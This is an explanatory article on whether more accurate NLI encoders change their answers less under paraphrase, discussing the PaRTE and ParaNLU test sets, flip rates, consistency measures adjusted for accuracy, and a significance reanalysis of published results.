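# Does higher task accuracy make language models robust to paraphrase? Evidence from bag-of-words, recurrent and transformer encoders

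## What would it mean for a model to be robust to paraphrase?

A language model is robust to paraphrase if its answer stays the same when the wording of its input changes but the meaning does not. Researchers often test for this with pairs of sentences, where the model has to judge whether the second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise). In one pair, the premise is that the cost of security when world leaders gather for next year's G8 summit near the Scottish town of Auchterarder "is expected to top $150 million". The hypothesis is that security spending at the summit will probably be more than $150 million. In a reworded version of the pair, the premise has "meet" instead of "gather" and "will top" instead of "is expected to top", while the hypothesis begins with the summit and has "likely" instead of "probably".

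The example comes from PaRTE, a test set of 1,126 items presented by Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023) in *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*. Each item matches an original premise and hypothesis with a reworded pair. The two premises and two hypotheses make four combinations, and a robust model gives the same answer to all of them. That answer need not be right. A program that replied "yes" to everything would be perfectly robust, and a robust model that gets the original pair wrong should get the reworded pair wrong as well.

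Accuracy and robustness are therefore different properties, and how much more accurate models also change their answers less often under paraphrase is an empirical question. A model that captured the meaning of both versions of an item would treat them alike, so accuracy gained this way should make a model more robust. But a model can also gain accuracy from regularities in a benchmark's phrasing, such as negation words that tend to occur with one label, and it may lose those gains when the phrasing changes.

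### Inference as a test of understanding

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging how one sentence, the premise, bears on the truth of another, the hypothesis. It usually has three labels, for a premise that entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). In the two-label form, recognizing textual entailment (RTE), the task is only to judge whether the hypothesis follows. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini launched RTE as a shared competition for research groups. Their account of it opens the *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) of PASCAL, the research network behind the event.

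Entailment here is looser than in logic. *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues, 2007) counts a hypothesis as entailed if a person with ordinary knowledge of the language and the world would infer that it is most likely true. By that rule, the G8 pair reads as a "yes". One "no" example pairs a text about an Italian digital rights group asking the government to investigate Sony with the hypothesis that Italy's government investigates Sony. Nearly all the words match, but the group has only requested an investigation.

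Paraphrase was part of the original motivation for RTE, which was meant to be a general test of whether a system can recognize the same meaning in different texts. A question-answering program, for example, has to recognize that "Peugeot manufactures cars" follows from a report of a visit to Peugeot's renovated car factory. Two sentences are paraphrases when each entails the other, so paraphrase is a special case of entailment. A model with a complete grasp of entailment would therefore be robust to paraphrase. If a model scores well on RTE but changes its answers when the sentences are reworded, part of its score must come from something other than a grasp of entailment.

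NLI is no longer central to evaluation. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers once used NLI benchmarks to claim state-of-the-art results for influential models such as BERT, but that among major large language models, only GPT-3 was released with a reported NLI score. The task still has practical uses. *Revisiting NLI* (Balamurali and Cheng, 2025) found that an off-the-shelf NLI model with a simple word-matching check was as accurate as GPT-4o (89.9 percent) at grading long answers to questions.

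### Strict and label-preserving paraphrase

On the strict view, a paraphrase has exactly the same meaning as the original. "Pat loves Chris" and "Chris is loved by Pat" come about as close to this as ordinary language allows. Bhagat and Hovy (2013), who give this example in *What Is a Paraphrase?*, note that most linguists accept approximate sameness, and list 25 kinds of change that produce it. For instance, they accept "cram in" as a paraphrase of "seat" in a sentence about school buses that hold 40 students, although "cram in" adds a complaint. For most of the 25 kinds, two annotators judged ten constructed sentence pairs per kind. They accepted 95 percent of the synonym substitutions and 85 percent of the changes from active to passive.

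The reworded G8 premise is not a strict paraphrase. Replacing "is expected to top" with "will top" turns a forecast into an assertion, which Bhagat and Hovy would class as a change of modality. The correct answer stays the same here because the hypothesis contains "probably". If the hypothesis had made its claim about the cost without that qualifier, the reworded premise would have supported it more strongly than the original did, and a change in the model's answer might have been partly justified. Verma and colleagues checked their items by hand for rewordings that altered the correct answer and removed the ones they found.

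ParaNLU, the other main test set in this literature, uses a looser standard. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, call a rewording label-preserving if it keeps the correct answer, does not contradict the rest of the problem, and stays consistent with the situation the original describes. They apply this standard to two tasks related to NLI. In defeasible NLI, the model has to say whether new information, called the update, makes a hypothesis more or less likely. In abductive NLI, it has to pick the more plausible of two explanations for a pair of observations.

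In one defeasible inference problem, a man is standing in front of a cashier at a grocery store, the hypothesis is that he is smiling, and the update is "The man got a discount." A label-preserving paraphrase of the update is "The man saved 10% with a coupon." The meaning differs slightly, since a discount need not involve a coupon or come to 10 percent, but both wordings make a smile more likely for the same reason. The standard still excludes some changes in meaning. In another example, two men carrying skateboards are adjusting their wheels as they walk. Srikanth and colleagues accept a version in which the men change the settings on their wheels but reject one in which they re-wax their boards.

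The looser standard suits ParaNLU, which is meant to test how a model would have answered if the problem's writer had chosen other words. But under this standard, a changed answer on ParaNLU can reflect a gap in knowledge as well as sensitivity to wording. For example, a model needs the knowledge that coupons lower prices to treat the two grocery-store updates alike.

### Prompt templates and adversarial edits

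Both test sets change the problem itself, as does *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), which rewrites each benchmark question in five ways and leaves the answer choices in their original order. The wording of the answer choices also affects accuracy. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), rewording only the wrong options of ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, lowered the accuracy of models with one, three and eight billion parameters by 12 to 13 percent.

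A prompt template, by contrast, is the fixed text that surrounds a problem given to a text-generating model, including the instruction, the headings and the format of the options. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) uses twelve templates that vary the instruction and the way of asking for a response but keep the task content unchanged. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) makes smaller edits, such as changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" or "A." to "A)". Even so, formatting can produce large differences in accuracy, according to work by Sclar and colleagues that *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) summarizes. A classifier built on BERT takes only the premise and the hypothesis as input, so it has no template to be sensitive to. Results about templates can't substitute for results about paraphrase, or vice versa.

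Adversarial tests use items meant to make models fail. Adversarial NLI, for example, collected its items over several rounds, with people and models in the loop, to make the best models fail. A high failure rate on such items partly reflects how they were collected. It shows that damaging inputs exist, but not how often an ordinary rewording would change an answer, which Srikanth and colleagues set out to measure.

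### Averaged word vectors

How a model responds to rewording depends partly on what information its encoder can capture. An encoder turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers), and a classifier, usually a small neural network, turns vectors into a label. The simplest encoder is the bag of words. In PaRTE's version, each word has a vector of 300 numbers from GloVe, a published dictionary of word vectors derived from 840 billion tokens of web text (a token is a word or a piece of one). The encoder averages the vectors of the words in a sentence. The classifier receives the average for the premise, the average for the hypothesis, and the absolute difference and product of the two averages, both computed coordinate by coordinate.

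In an invented example of this with two numbers per word, "Pat" is (1, 2), "loves" and "loved" are both (4, 1), "Chris" is (1, 3), "adores" is (3.7, 1.6), "is" is (0, 1) and "by" is (1, 0). The vectors of "Pat loves Chris" sum to (6, 6), so their average is (2, 2).

| Sentence | Average vector | Same meaning as "Pat loves Chris"? |
|---|---|---|
| Pat loves Chris | (2, 2) | – |
| Chris loves Pat | (2, 2) | No |
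| Pat adores Chris | (1.9, 2.2) | Nearly |
| Chris is loved by Pat | (1.4, 1.4) | Yes |

Swapping the subject and object doesn't change the average, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The synonym moves the average slightly, by a third of the distance between "loves" and "adores". The passive sentence moves it furthest, even though it is the strictest paraphrase. Whether a move changes the answer depends on the classifier. Suppose the other sentence is held fixed and the classifier outputs "entailed" whenever the two coordinates sum to more than 3. Then the synonym does not change the answer, because the sum is 4.1, but the passive does, because the sum falls to 2.8.

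An encoder that averages word vectors would look perfectly robust in a test that only shuffled words, because averaging discards word order. But given "Pat loves Chris" as premise and "Chris loves Pat" as hypothesis, it produces the same two vectors as if the hypothesis had repeated the premise word for word, so no classifier on top of it can tell the two cases apart. A paraphrase test checks only whether the answer stays the same when the meaning does. Understanding would also require the answer to change when a change of meaning calls for it.

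Shared words are a poor guide to entailment. In the first RTE challenge, the answer was "no" more often than "yes" for pairs with very high word overlap, as the organizers noted in the PASCAL proceedings. Madaan and colleagues report that BERT-style models did worse on HANS, a later NLI test set with examples that word overlap does not solve, than on earlier datasets. A classifier may make little use of word order even if its encoder can represent it.

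"Bag of words" also refers to more than one design. The version Srikanth and colleagues trained for ParaNLU includes features for sequences of up to four words, so "Pat loves" and "Chris loves" are distinct inputs and the model keeps some local word order.

### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time. The recurrent networks in these comparisons are long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which carry a vector called the state from each word to the next. At each word, an LSTM computes a new state from that word and the old state, using learned gates with values between 0 and 1 to set how much of the old state to keep. A bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) adds a right-to-left pass and joins the two states at each word. Pooling then reduces these vectors to one sentence vector by taking either the largest value in each coordinate (max-pooling)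 or the average. Verma and colleagues describe max-pooling in their main text and averaging in their appendix.

The state at "loves" depends on whether "Pat" or "Chris" came before it, so word order can now affect the result. But the BiLSTM in PaRTE starts from the same GloVe vectors as the bag of words and learns everything else from the task's labelled examples.

Transformers update the vectors of all tokens together, in a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention computes how much weight each token gives to the others and mixes their vectors in those proportions. Position signals supply the word order. GloVe has a single vector for "top", whether the word refers to a hilltop, a shirt or, as in the G8 premise, exceeding a sum. In a transformer, the vector for "top" also depends on "cost" and "$150 million". Premise and hypothesis usually enter as one sequence, so attention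 can link a word in one directly to a word in the other, whereas the two simpler encoders compress each sentence separately before the two are compared.

The transformers in these studies are also pretrained, meaning they are trained on large amounts of general text before any task. BERT learns by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. RoBERTa keeps BERT's basic design but trains on far more text, about 30 billion tokens for the base version by Srikanth and colleagues' count. DeBERTa represents a token's content and position separately, and its third version learns to detect words that another network has swapped in. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on labelled examples of one task. Because the RTE training sets are too small for networks of this size, Verma and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI, a large NLI collection with three labels, and merged "contradiction"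 and "neutral" into "not entailed" for the test.

GPT-style models are also transformers, but they predict each token only from the tokens before it and generate text by repeating that prediction. This lets a user prompt the model, which means stating a task in words and taking the continuation as the answer, without changing the model's weights. For PaRTE, Verma and colleagues gave GPT-3 the premise, the hypothesis and a question asking whether one entails the other. They limited the reply to a single token, which was always "yes" or "no". For ParaNLU, Srikanth and colleagues put 36 solved examples into the prompt for Curie, a GPT-3 model.

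A prompted model's NLI accuracy depends a good deal on how many examples the prompt contains. Madaan and colleagues tested six base models from the Llama and Mistral families on five NLI benchmarks. Without examples, accuracy was rather poor on four of the five. A single example improved it greatly, but there was little further gain after three or four. When GPT-3 and RoBERTa differ on PaRTE, the cause could be their size, their pretraining, the direction they process text in, or that only RoBERTa was trained on the task.

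## How is sensitivity to rewording measured, and how does it depend on accuracy?

The most obvious measure is the accuracy gap, the difference between a model's accuracy on the original items and its accuracy on the reworded ones. The gap can be zero even when many answers change. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 original items right, and rewording turns 8 of its right answers wrong and 8 of its wrong answers right. Its accuracy is 80 percent both times, but it has changed its answer on 16 items.

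The flip rate, the share of examples on which the prediction changes after paraphrasing, counts all 16 changes. With two labels, every change is either from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The flip rate adds the shares of these two kinds of change, while the accuracy gap subtracts one from the other, so opposite changes cancel. Verma and colleagues chose the flip rate as PaRTE's main statistic partly for this reason, and partly because a robust model should keep its wrong answers as well as its right ones. No model's accuracy on PaRTE changed by more than 1.8 percentage points, yet the flip rates ranged from 8 to 17 percent.

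The accuracy gap is still useful for checking whether a benchmark's original wording favours a model, for instance because the items leaked into its training data. If the model memorized the items, rewording them should flip many more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 large language models on reworded factual and mathematical questions and found many flips in both directions, which memorization alone can't explain.

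### Agreement between two phrasings

PaRTE's flip rate compares one original with one rewording. ParaNLU has a bucket of paraphrases for each problem, so any two of them can form a pair. Srikanth and colleagues proposed paraphrastic consistency (P_C), the probability that a model gets both paraphrases in a pair right or both wrong.

P_C depends only on the accuracy within each bucket. Let θ be the share of a problem's phrasings that the model gets right, and pick two phrasings independently at random. The model is right on both with probability θ² and wrong on both with probability (1 − θ)². These add up to 1 − 2θ(1 − θ), where θ(1 − θ) is the chance of a right answer followed by a wrong one, and the 2 covers the opposite order. Averaging over buckets, which the symbol E stands for, gives

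P_C = 1 − 2·E[θ(1 − θ)].

A bucket contributes no disagreement if the model gets every phrasing in it right or every phrasing wrong. It contributes the most at θ = 0.5, where two phrasings agree only half the time. In a task with two labels, two answers that are both right or both wrong must be the same answer, so 1 − P_C is the expected flip rate between two randomly chosen phrasings.

The product θ(1 − θ) is also a variance. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, it is the variance of correctness within one bucket. The variance over all answers is A(1 − A), where A is overall accuracy. Because A is the average of θ, the average of θ² equals A² plus the variance of θ, and so the total splits into two parts:

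A(1 − A) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ).

The within-bucket part, E[θ(1 − θ)], comes from differences between phrasings of the same problem. The between-bucket part, Var(θ), comes from some problems being harder for the model than others. The variance share from paraphrasing, or PVAP, is the within-bucket part divided by the total:

PVAP = E[θ(1 − θ)] / [A(1 − A)].

Three hypothetical models, based on a comparison by Srikanth and colleagues, show what these quantities measure beyond accuracy. Each model answers five phrasings of each of five problems and gets 20 of the 25 answers right. The five phrasings represent all possible phrasings of a problem.

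| Accuracy in the five buckets | Overall accuracy | Within-bucket variance | P_C | PVAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.096 | 0.808 | 0.6 |

The model in the top row fails every wording of one problem, so none of its errors are due to phrasing. The model in the middle row can solve every problem but fails one wording of each. An ordinary benchmark, with one wording per problem, would give both models an expected score of 80 percent. In the bottom row, wording has a large effect on two problems and none on the other three.

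Attributing the within-bucket part to wording is safe only if nothing else varies between answers. Many language models pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two GPT models scored answers to 29 questions 50 times each, without any rewording, and 44.7 percent of the variance in scores was between repeated runs on the same question. Faghih and colleagues avoid this by using deterministic decoding, which removes the random choice.

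### The minimum consistency at a given accuracy

The between-bucket variance can't be negative, so the within-bucket variance can't exceed A(1 − A). It follows that

P_C ≥ 1 − 2A(1 − A).

This minimum is 0.5 at 50 percent accuracy, 0.68 at 80 percent and 0.905 at 95 percent. A model with 95 percent accuracy therefore gives conflicting answers on at most 9.5 percent of pairs, because it has few wrong answers to conflict with its right ones. If a model starts with 50 percent accuracy and a P_C of 0.6, any training that raises its accuracy to 95 percent must also raise its P_C by at least 0.3.

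Higher accuracy forces up only the minimum P_C, though. The maximum is 1 at any accuracy a model can reach by solving every paraphrase of some problems and no paraphrase of the others. A model with low accuracy and a P_C of 0.95 can therefore become less consistent as its accuracy improves.

PaRTE's flip rate has a slightly different limit, because it compares two fixed versions of each item. If a model is 80 percent accurate on both versions, its flip rate can reach 40 percent, which happens when it gets no item wrong in both. At 95 percent accuracy, the limit is 10 percent. If the errors on the two versions were unrelated, the flip rates would be 32 and 9.5 percent, the same as for a model at the minimum P_C.

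The minimum is therefore the agreement expected by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, worked this out to study whether people and image classifiers make mistakes on the same pictures. If two observers have accuracies p and q and their errors are independent, they agree (both are right or both are wrong) at a rate of pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). When p and q both equal A, this is 1 − 2A(1 − A). *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), also on vision models, rejects raw agreement as a measure of consistency because it mostly reflects accuracy.

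Both papers correct for chance with Cohen's kappa, a statistic first used for agreement between human raters:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means complete agreement. For paraphrase, the two observers are the model reading one phrasing and the model reading another. Observed agreement is then P_C, chance agreement is its minimum, and the formula reduces to κ = 1 − PVAP. PVAP is therefore a measure of inconsistency adjusted for accuracy.

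*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa, for two equally accurate observers, as the probability that one copies the other's response, assuming it otherwise responds independently. In the bottom row of the table, κ is 0.4, so the model behaves as if it carried its success or failure over from one phrasing to the next 40 percent of the time and otherwise drew afresh with an 80 percent chance of being right. The resulting agreement is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.68 = 0.808, as shown in the table.

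### What the adjustment leaves in

Klein and colleagues point out that kappa is not fully independent of accuracy. It is undefined for two perfect observers, who have no errors to compare, and very noisy when both are nearly perfect. In their simulations of single pairs of classifiers, the 95 percent confidence intervals spanned about 0.2 even with 400 trials, and the estimates were too low when accuracy was extreme and trials were few. PVAP has the same problem because its denominator shrinks as accuracy rises. An error of 0.01 in P_C shifts PVAP by 0.02 at 50 percent accuracy, by 0.03 at 80 percent and by more than 0.10 at 95 percent.

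PVAP can also rise when a model's handling of wording hasn't changed. A model with bucket accuracies of 1, 1, 1, 0.8 and 0 has an accuracy of 76 percent, a P_C of 0.936 and a PVAP of 0.18. Suppose it learns the fact it needed for the last problem and now solves that problem in every phrasing. Accuracy rises to 96 percent, but P_C stays at 0.936 because the only inconsistent bucket is unchanged. PVAP rises to 0.83 because the between-bucket variance has nearly disappeared and wording accounts for most of the remaining variance.

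This makes a fall in PVAP easier to interpret than a rise. If PVAP falls while accuracy climbs above 50 percent, within-bucket variance has fallen faster than total variance, which higher accuracy alone does not require. If PVAP rises instead, the model may have become more sensitive to wording, or there may just be no problems left that it gets wrong in every phrasing.

### Models that favour one label

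A model that always gives the same label has perfect consistency. All the phrasings in a bucket share a correct answer, so the model is right on every phrasing of some problems and wrong on every phrasing of the others. Its flip rate is 0, its P_C is 1 and its PVAP is 0, even though its accuracy is 50 percent on a test with two equally common labels. Adjusting for accuracy doesn't change this, because kappa is also 1. A few of the weaker models that Srikanth and colleagues trained always give the same label.

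Weaker forms of the same bias are harder to spot. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 90 percent of the phrasings of every problem, regardless of the correct answer. Its θ is 0.9 for problems whose answer is "yes" and 0.1 for the rest. On a balanced test, its P_C is 0.82, well above the minimum of 0.5 for its accuracy, and its PVAP is only 0.36. This model would look more consistent than the one in the middle row of the table, which can solve every problem in at least one wording.

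One remedy is to compute kappa on the model's labels instead of on whether they are correct, which Klein and colleagues describe as the more typical use of kappa. Two independent answers that are each "yes" 90 percent of the time agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. The observed agreement is also 0.82, so kappa on labels is 0. This version of kappa is undefined for the model that never varies its label. A simpler check is to look at accuracy alongside any consistency figure and distrust high consistency when accuracy is near chance.

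### The size and content of buckets

θ is the model's accuracy over all the ways of wording a problem. A real bucket holds only a few of them, and using its observed accuracy in place of θ makes a model look more consistent than it is. The formula for P_C assumes that the two phrasings are drawn independently, so with n phrasings in a bucket, there is a 1 in n chance of drawing the same one twice, which always counts as agreement. On average, the estimated within-bucket variance is only (n − 1)/n of its true value.

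ParaNLU's buckets contain 7.3 to 8.4 paraphrases on average, depending on the source of the problems. Srikanth and colleagues' formula uses the observed bucket accuracies directly, so it understates the within-bucket variance by about 12 to 14 percent. A reported P_C of 0.90 would be roughly 0.885 after correction. Comparing only distinct phrasings, or multiplying the within-bucket variance by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of paraphrases in the bucket, removes the bias. For models tested on the same buckets of equal size, the correction scales every value of 1 − P_C by the same factor, so it does not change their ranking.

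The choice of problems has a larger effect. Adding five problems that the model in the middle row of the table always fails raises its P_C from 0.68 to 0.84 and lowers its PVAP from 1 to 0.33, even though its behavior on the original five is unchanged. This makes values of either measure hard to compare across tests.

The same issue arises within ParaNLU. Srikanth and colleagues deliberately sampled problems across the whole range of a RoBERTa model's confidence in the correct answer, so problems that the model got wrong or answered with low confidence are more common in the sample than in the original test sets. To adjust for this, they also report a corrected P_C and a corrected accuracy, which weight the confidence buckets to match the original test set. These figures estimate how the model would behave on ordinary items from the benchmark.

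### Measures used for recent language models

Studies of large language models often report the best and worst cases for each bucket. Faghih and colleagues count the share of questions that a model answers correctly in all phrasings, the share it answers correctly in at least one, and the share of buckets with conflicting answers. For the three models in the table, the first share is 80, 0 and 60 percent, the second is 80, 100 and 100 percent, and the third is 0, 100 and 40 percent. If the only labels are "right" and "wrong", the third share equals the second minus the first.

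These measures depend on the number of phrasings. A model that is right on 90 percent of the phrasings of every problem has a P_C of 0.82 however many phrasings are tested, but the extremes drift apart:

| Phrasings per problem | Right on all | Conflicting answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 18% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% |

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* counts the different answers a model gives across six versions of each question. On average, models gave more than one answer to 15 to 30 percent of questions. That range can't be compared with PaRTE's flip rates of 8 to 17 percent, because those come from two versions per item.

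Faghih and colleagues take a correct answer to at least one phrasing as a sign of latent knowledge, meaning that the model has the answer but doesn't reliably produce it. They argue that a model is very unlikely to guess correctly when it has to write out the answer, such as the name of a capital city. The argument fails for tasks with few options, because random guessing on five phrasings of a yes-or-no question would be right at least once 97 percent of the time.

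They also report a mismatch rate, the share of questions on which the answer to the original wording differs from the most common answer across all phrasings. Like the flip rate, it captures changes that cancel out in the accuracy gap, and in one case it was 23 percent when the gap was zero. It is less sensitive to isolated slips than P_C. In the middle row of the table, if the original wording is equally likely to be any of the five, it is the odd one out in a fifth of the problems, which gives a mismatch rate of 20 percent, whereas two random phrasings disagree 32 percent of the time.

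When an answer can be wrong in several ways, Faghih and colleagues generalize 1 − P_C to the probability that two random phrasings receive different labels. They calculate it as 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of the labels in a bucket. The result depends on what counts as a label. Suppose a model answers 12, 15 and 19 to three phrasings of a sum whose answer is 10. The model is perfectly consistent if the labels are "right" and "wrong", but completely inconsistent if each number is its own label.

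Chance agreement also depends on the number of answer options, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which measures how similar different language models' mistakes are, adjusts for this. At 50 percent accuracy, unrelated answers match 50 percent of the time with two options and 33 percent with four, if wrong answers are spread evenly over the three incorrect options. At 95 percent accuracy the difference almost vanishes, because nearly all the agreement is on the correct answer.

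### Which measure fits which question

The flip rate and P_C, without adjustment for accuracy, are the right measures of how often rewording a request would change the reply. Users benefit when a model flips less, even if the reason is that it makes fewer mistakes. When every wording has to work, as in a service whose many users phrase requests in their own way, accuracy on all phrasings is more relevant, provided that the number of phrasings is fixed in advance. The accuracy gap is enough for judging whether a benchmark's average score stays about the same after rewording.

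P_C alone can't show whether accuracy gained from pretraining, task training or size makes a model treat different wordings more alike, since P_C may rise only because higher accuracy has raised its minimum. It has to be read with PVAP, after checking that the model doesn't strongly prefer one label. If P_C rises and PVAP falls, the model's sensitivity to wording has fallen by more than its higher accuracy required. If P_C rises and PVAP doesn't fall, the model changes its answers less often, but that may be only because it makes fewer errors for rewording to flip.

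## Do more accurate encoders change their answers less often?

On PaRTE, BERT and RoBERTa were more accurate than the bag of words and the BiLSTM, and they changed fewer answers after rewording. GPT-3 fits this pattern less well, because it was more accurate than BERT but changed slightly more answers. To interpret these results, we need to know how much of the differences chance could explain, and how many answers we should expect a model to change given its accuracy.

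### Building the test set

Verma and colleagues started with the 2,400 test pairs from the first three RTE challenges. They used a paraphrasing program to generate three new versions of every premise and every hypothesis, 14,400 sentences in all. The program's developers had built it by fine-tuning T5, a transformer that turns one text into another, on PAWS, a paraphrase dataset from Google.

Most of the new sentences were too close to the originals to be useful, so Verma and colleagues dropped every sentence whose Jaccard index with its original was above 0.75. This index is the number of distinct words two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words in the two together. The reworded G8 premise only just passes, since it and the original share 17 of their 24 distinct words, an index of about 0.71. The filter left 956 premises and 1,493 hypotheses, only 17 percent of the new sentences.

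Crowd workers then marked each remaining paraphrase as grammatical or not and rated from 0 to 100 how closely its meaning matched the original. Verma and colleagues kept the grammatical ones rated above 75, which left 550 premises and 800 hypotheses. They checked grammar because grammatical errors in the hypotheses of an earlier RTE test set built around paraphrase helped give away the label, so a model could score points without using the premise. Their own paraphraser made some grammatical errors, such as turning the headline "British servicemen detained" into "British servicemen detained by British servicemen detained".

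If several versions of a sentence passed, the best-rated one went into the test set. Of the 2,400 original pairs, 914 had at least one usable rewording. In 132 of these, both the premise and the hypothesis had one, so each pair produced three items: one with a new premise, one with a new hypothesis and one with both. The total was 1,178 items. Verma and colleagues read them and removed 52, about 4 percent, because the rewording might have changed the correct answer.

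Of the remaining 1,126 items, 402 have only a new premise, 602 have only a new hypothesis and 122 have both. So in almost nine items out of ten, either the premise or the hypothesis is unchanged.

### Accuracy and flip rates

Verma and colleagues trained four of their five models on MNLI. The bag of words and the BiLSTM made 15 passes through the training data, and BERT-large and RoBERTa-large made five. After each pass, the researchers measured accuracy on a separate set of reworded RTE items, and they used the most accurate version of each model. This selection may have favoured versions that cope well with rewordings from this paraphraser. GPT-3 had no equivalent selection. It answered zero-shot, with no solved examples in its prompt, and the researchers used a single prompt template.

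| Model | Accuracy on original items | Accuracy on reworded items | Flip rate | Flips in 1,126 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 54.0% | 54.7% | 15.3% | 172 |
| BiLSTM | 51.6% | 51.2% | 16.7% | 188 |
| BERT | 72.1% | 72.6% | 9.5% | 107 |
| RoBERTa | 83.8% | 82.6% | 8.0% | 90 |
| GPT-3 | 80.9% | 79.1% | 10.1% | 114 |

The last column is not in the paper, but it follows from the flip rates. The percentages also determine how many flips went in each direction. RoBERTa was right on 944 original items and 930 reworded ones, and it changed 90 answers. The only split that fits is 52 changes from right to wrong and 38 from wrong to right. The same calculation for the other models gives these counts:

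| Model | Right on both versions | Wrong on both versions | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 526 | 428 | 82 | 90 |
| BiLSTM | 485 | 453 | 96 | 92 |
| BERT | 761 | 258 | 51 | 56 |
| RoBERTa | 892 | 144 | 52 | 38 |
| GPT-3 | 844 | 168 | 67 | 47 |

Verma and colleagues report that the transformers were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. RoBERTa changed 20.9 percent of its wrong answers and 5.5 percent of its right ones. Verma and colleagues suggest that the models' confidence in each answer might help explain the difference. Borderline items are probably more common among a good model's errors.

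But arithmetic largely explains this gap. If a model is equally accurate on both versions, it must change as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right. RoBERTa had about five times as many right answers as wrong ones, so the same number of changes is a much larger share of the wrong answers. Any model that is right more than half the time will show this pattern if rewording doesn't change its accuracy.

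Under paraphrase, the bag-of-words model changed 13.5 percent of its right answers and 17.4 percent of its wrong ones. RoBERTa's right answers were much more stable than the bag-of-words model's, but its wrong answers were no more stable. RoBERTa's lower flip rate comes from more stable right answers and fewer wrong ones.

Flip rates did not differ meaningfully between items whose correct answer was "entailed" and those whose correct answer was "not entailed". They also showed no consistent trend across the tasks that the original RTE pairs came from, such as question answering and summarization.

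### Rewording both sentences

All five models changed their answers more often when both sentences were new than when only one was. The difference was 4.0 percentage points for the bag of words, 6.0 for the BiLSTM, 5.0 for BERT, 4.8 for RoBERTa and 3.6 for GPT-3. The three transformers changed 12 to 14 percent of their answers on items with two new sentences. Verma and colleagues therefore temper their overall finding that current models are robust on the great majority of items.

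The increase comes from few items. BERT flipped on 17 of the 122 items with two new sentences, compared with the 11 expected at its rate for one new sentence. No model's increase is large enough to rule out chance. The five results also come from the same 122 items, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five separate tests.

We would expect some increase anyway, because a second rewording gives the answer another chance to flip. If each rewording independently reversed BERT's answer 9 percent of the time, about 16 percent of the items with two new sentences would flip, after allowing for cases where the second reversal undoes the first. BERT's actual rate was 14 percent, which doesn't suggest that two rewordings together flip more answers than their separate effects would predict. Because PaRTE mostly changes one sentence at a time, its headline flip rates probably understate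 how often answers would flip if someone reworded the whole problem.

### Two readings of the results

Verma and colleagues conclude that, among the models trained for the task, the more accurate ones changed fewer answers. RoBERTa did best on both measures, followed by BERT, the bag of words and the BiLSTM. They also conclude that better performance alone might not make a model more robust, because GPT-3 was almost nine points more accurate than BERT but changed more answers.

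The second conclusion relies on a difference of seven flips, and the paper includes no significance test. Its totals are enough for a rough one. If another 1,126 items of the same kind had gone into the test, the flip rates would have come out a little differently, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For a flip rate F on n items, it is √(F(1 − F)/n), or about 0.9 percentage points for both BERT and GPT-3. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a difference between two models as the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed difference. Applied to PaRTE, this gives:

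| Comparison | Extra flips by the first model | Difference in flip rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and BERT | 7 | 0.6 points | −1.8 to 3.1 |
| BERT and RoBERTa | 17 | 1.5 points | −0.8 to 3.8 |
| GPT-3 and RoBERTa | 24 | 2.1 points | −0.2 to 4.5 |
| BiLSTM and bag of words | 16 | 1.4 points | −1.6 to 4.4 |
| Bag of words and BERT | 65 | 5.8 points | 3.1 to 8.5 |
| BiLSTM and BERT | 81 | 7.2 points | 4.4 to 10.0 |

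The interval for the difference between GPT-3 and BERT extends well to both sides of zero, so the data don't show which of the two flips more. The first conclusion is also weaker, because the difference between BERT and RoBERTa could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two simple encoders. Only the large gap between the simple encoders and the transformers is unlikely to be due to chance. PaRTE therefore supports a difference between two groups of trained models, but not a steady fall in flips as accuracy rises.

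When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends comparing them item by item, which is more sensitive because it removes the variation that comes from some items being harder for both models. This comparison needs the individual answers, and the paper reports only totals, but the totals still limit what the comparison could find. In an exact test of this kind, a difference of seven flips would be significant at the 5 percent level only if at least 106 of BERT's 107 flips were on items where GPT-3 also flipped. That much overlap is very unlikely between two models this different.

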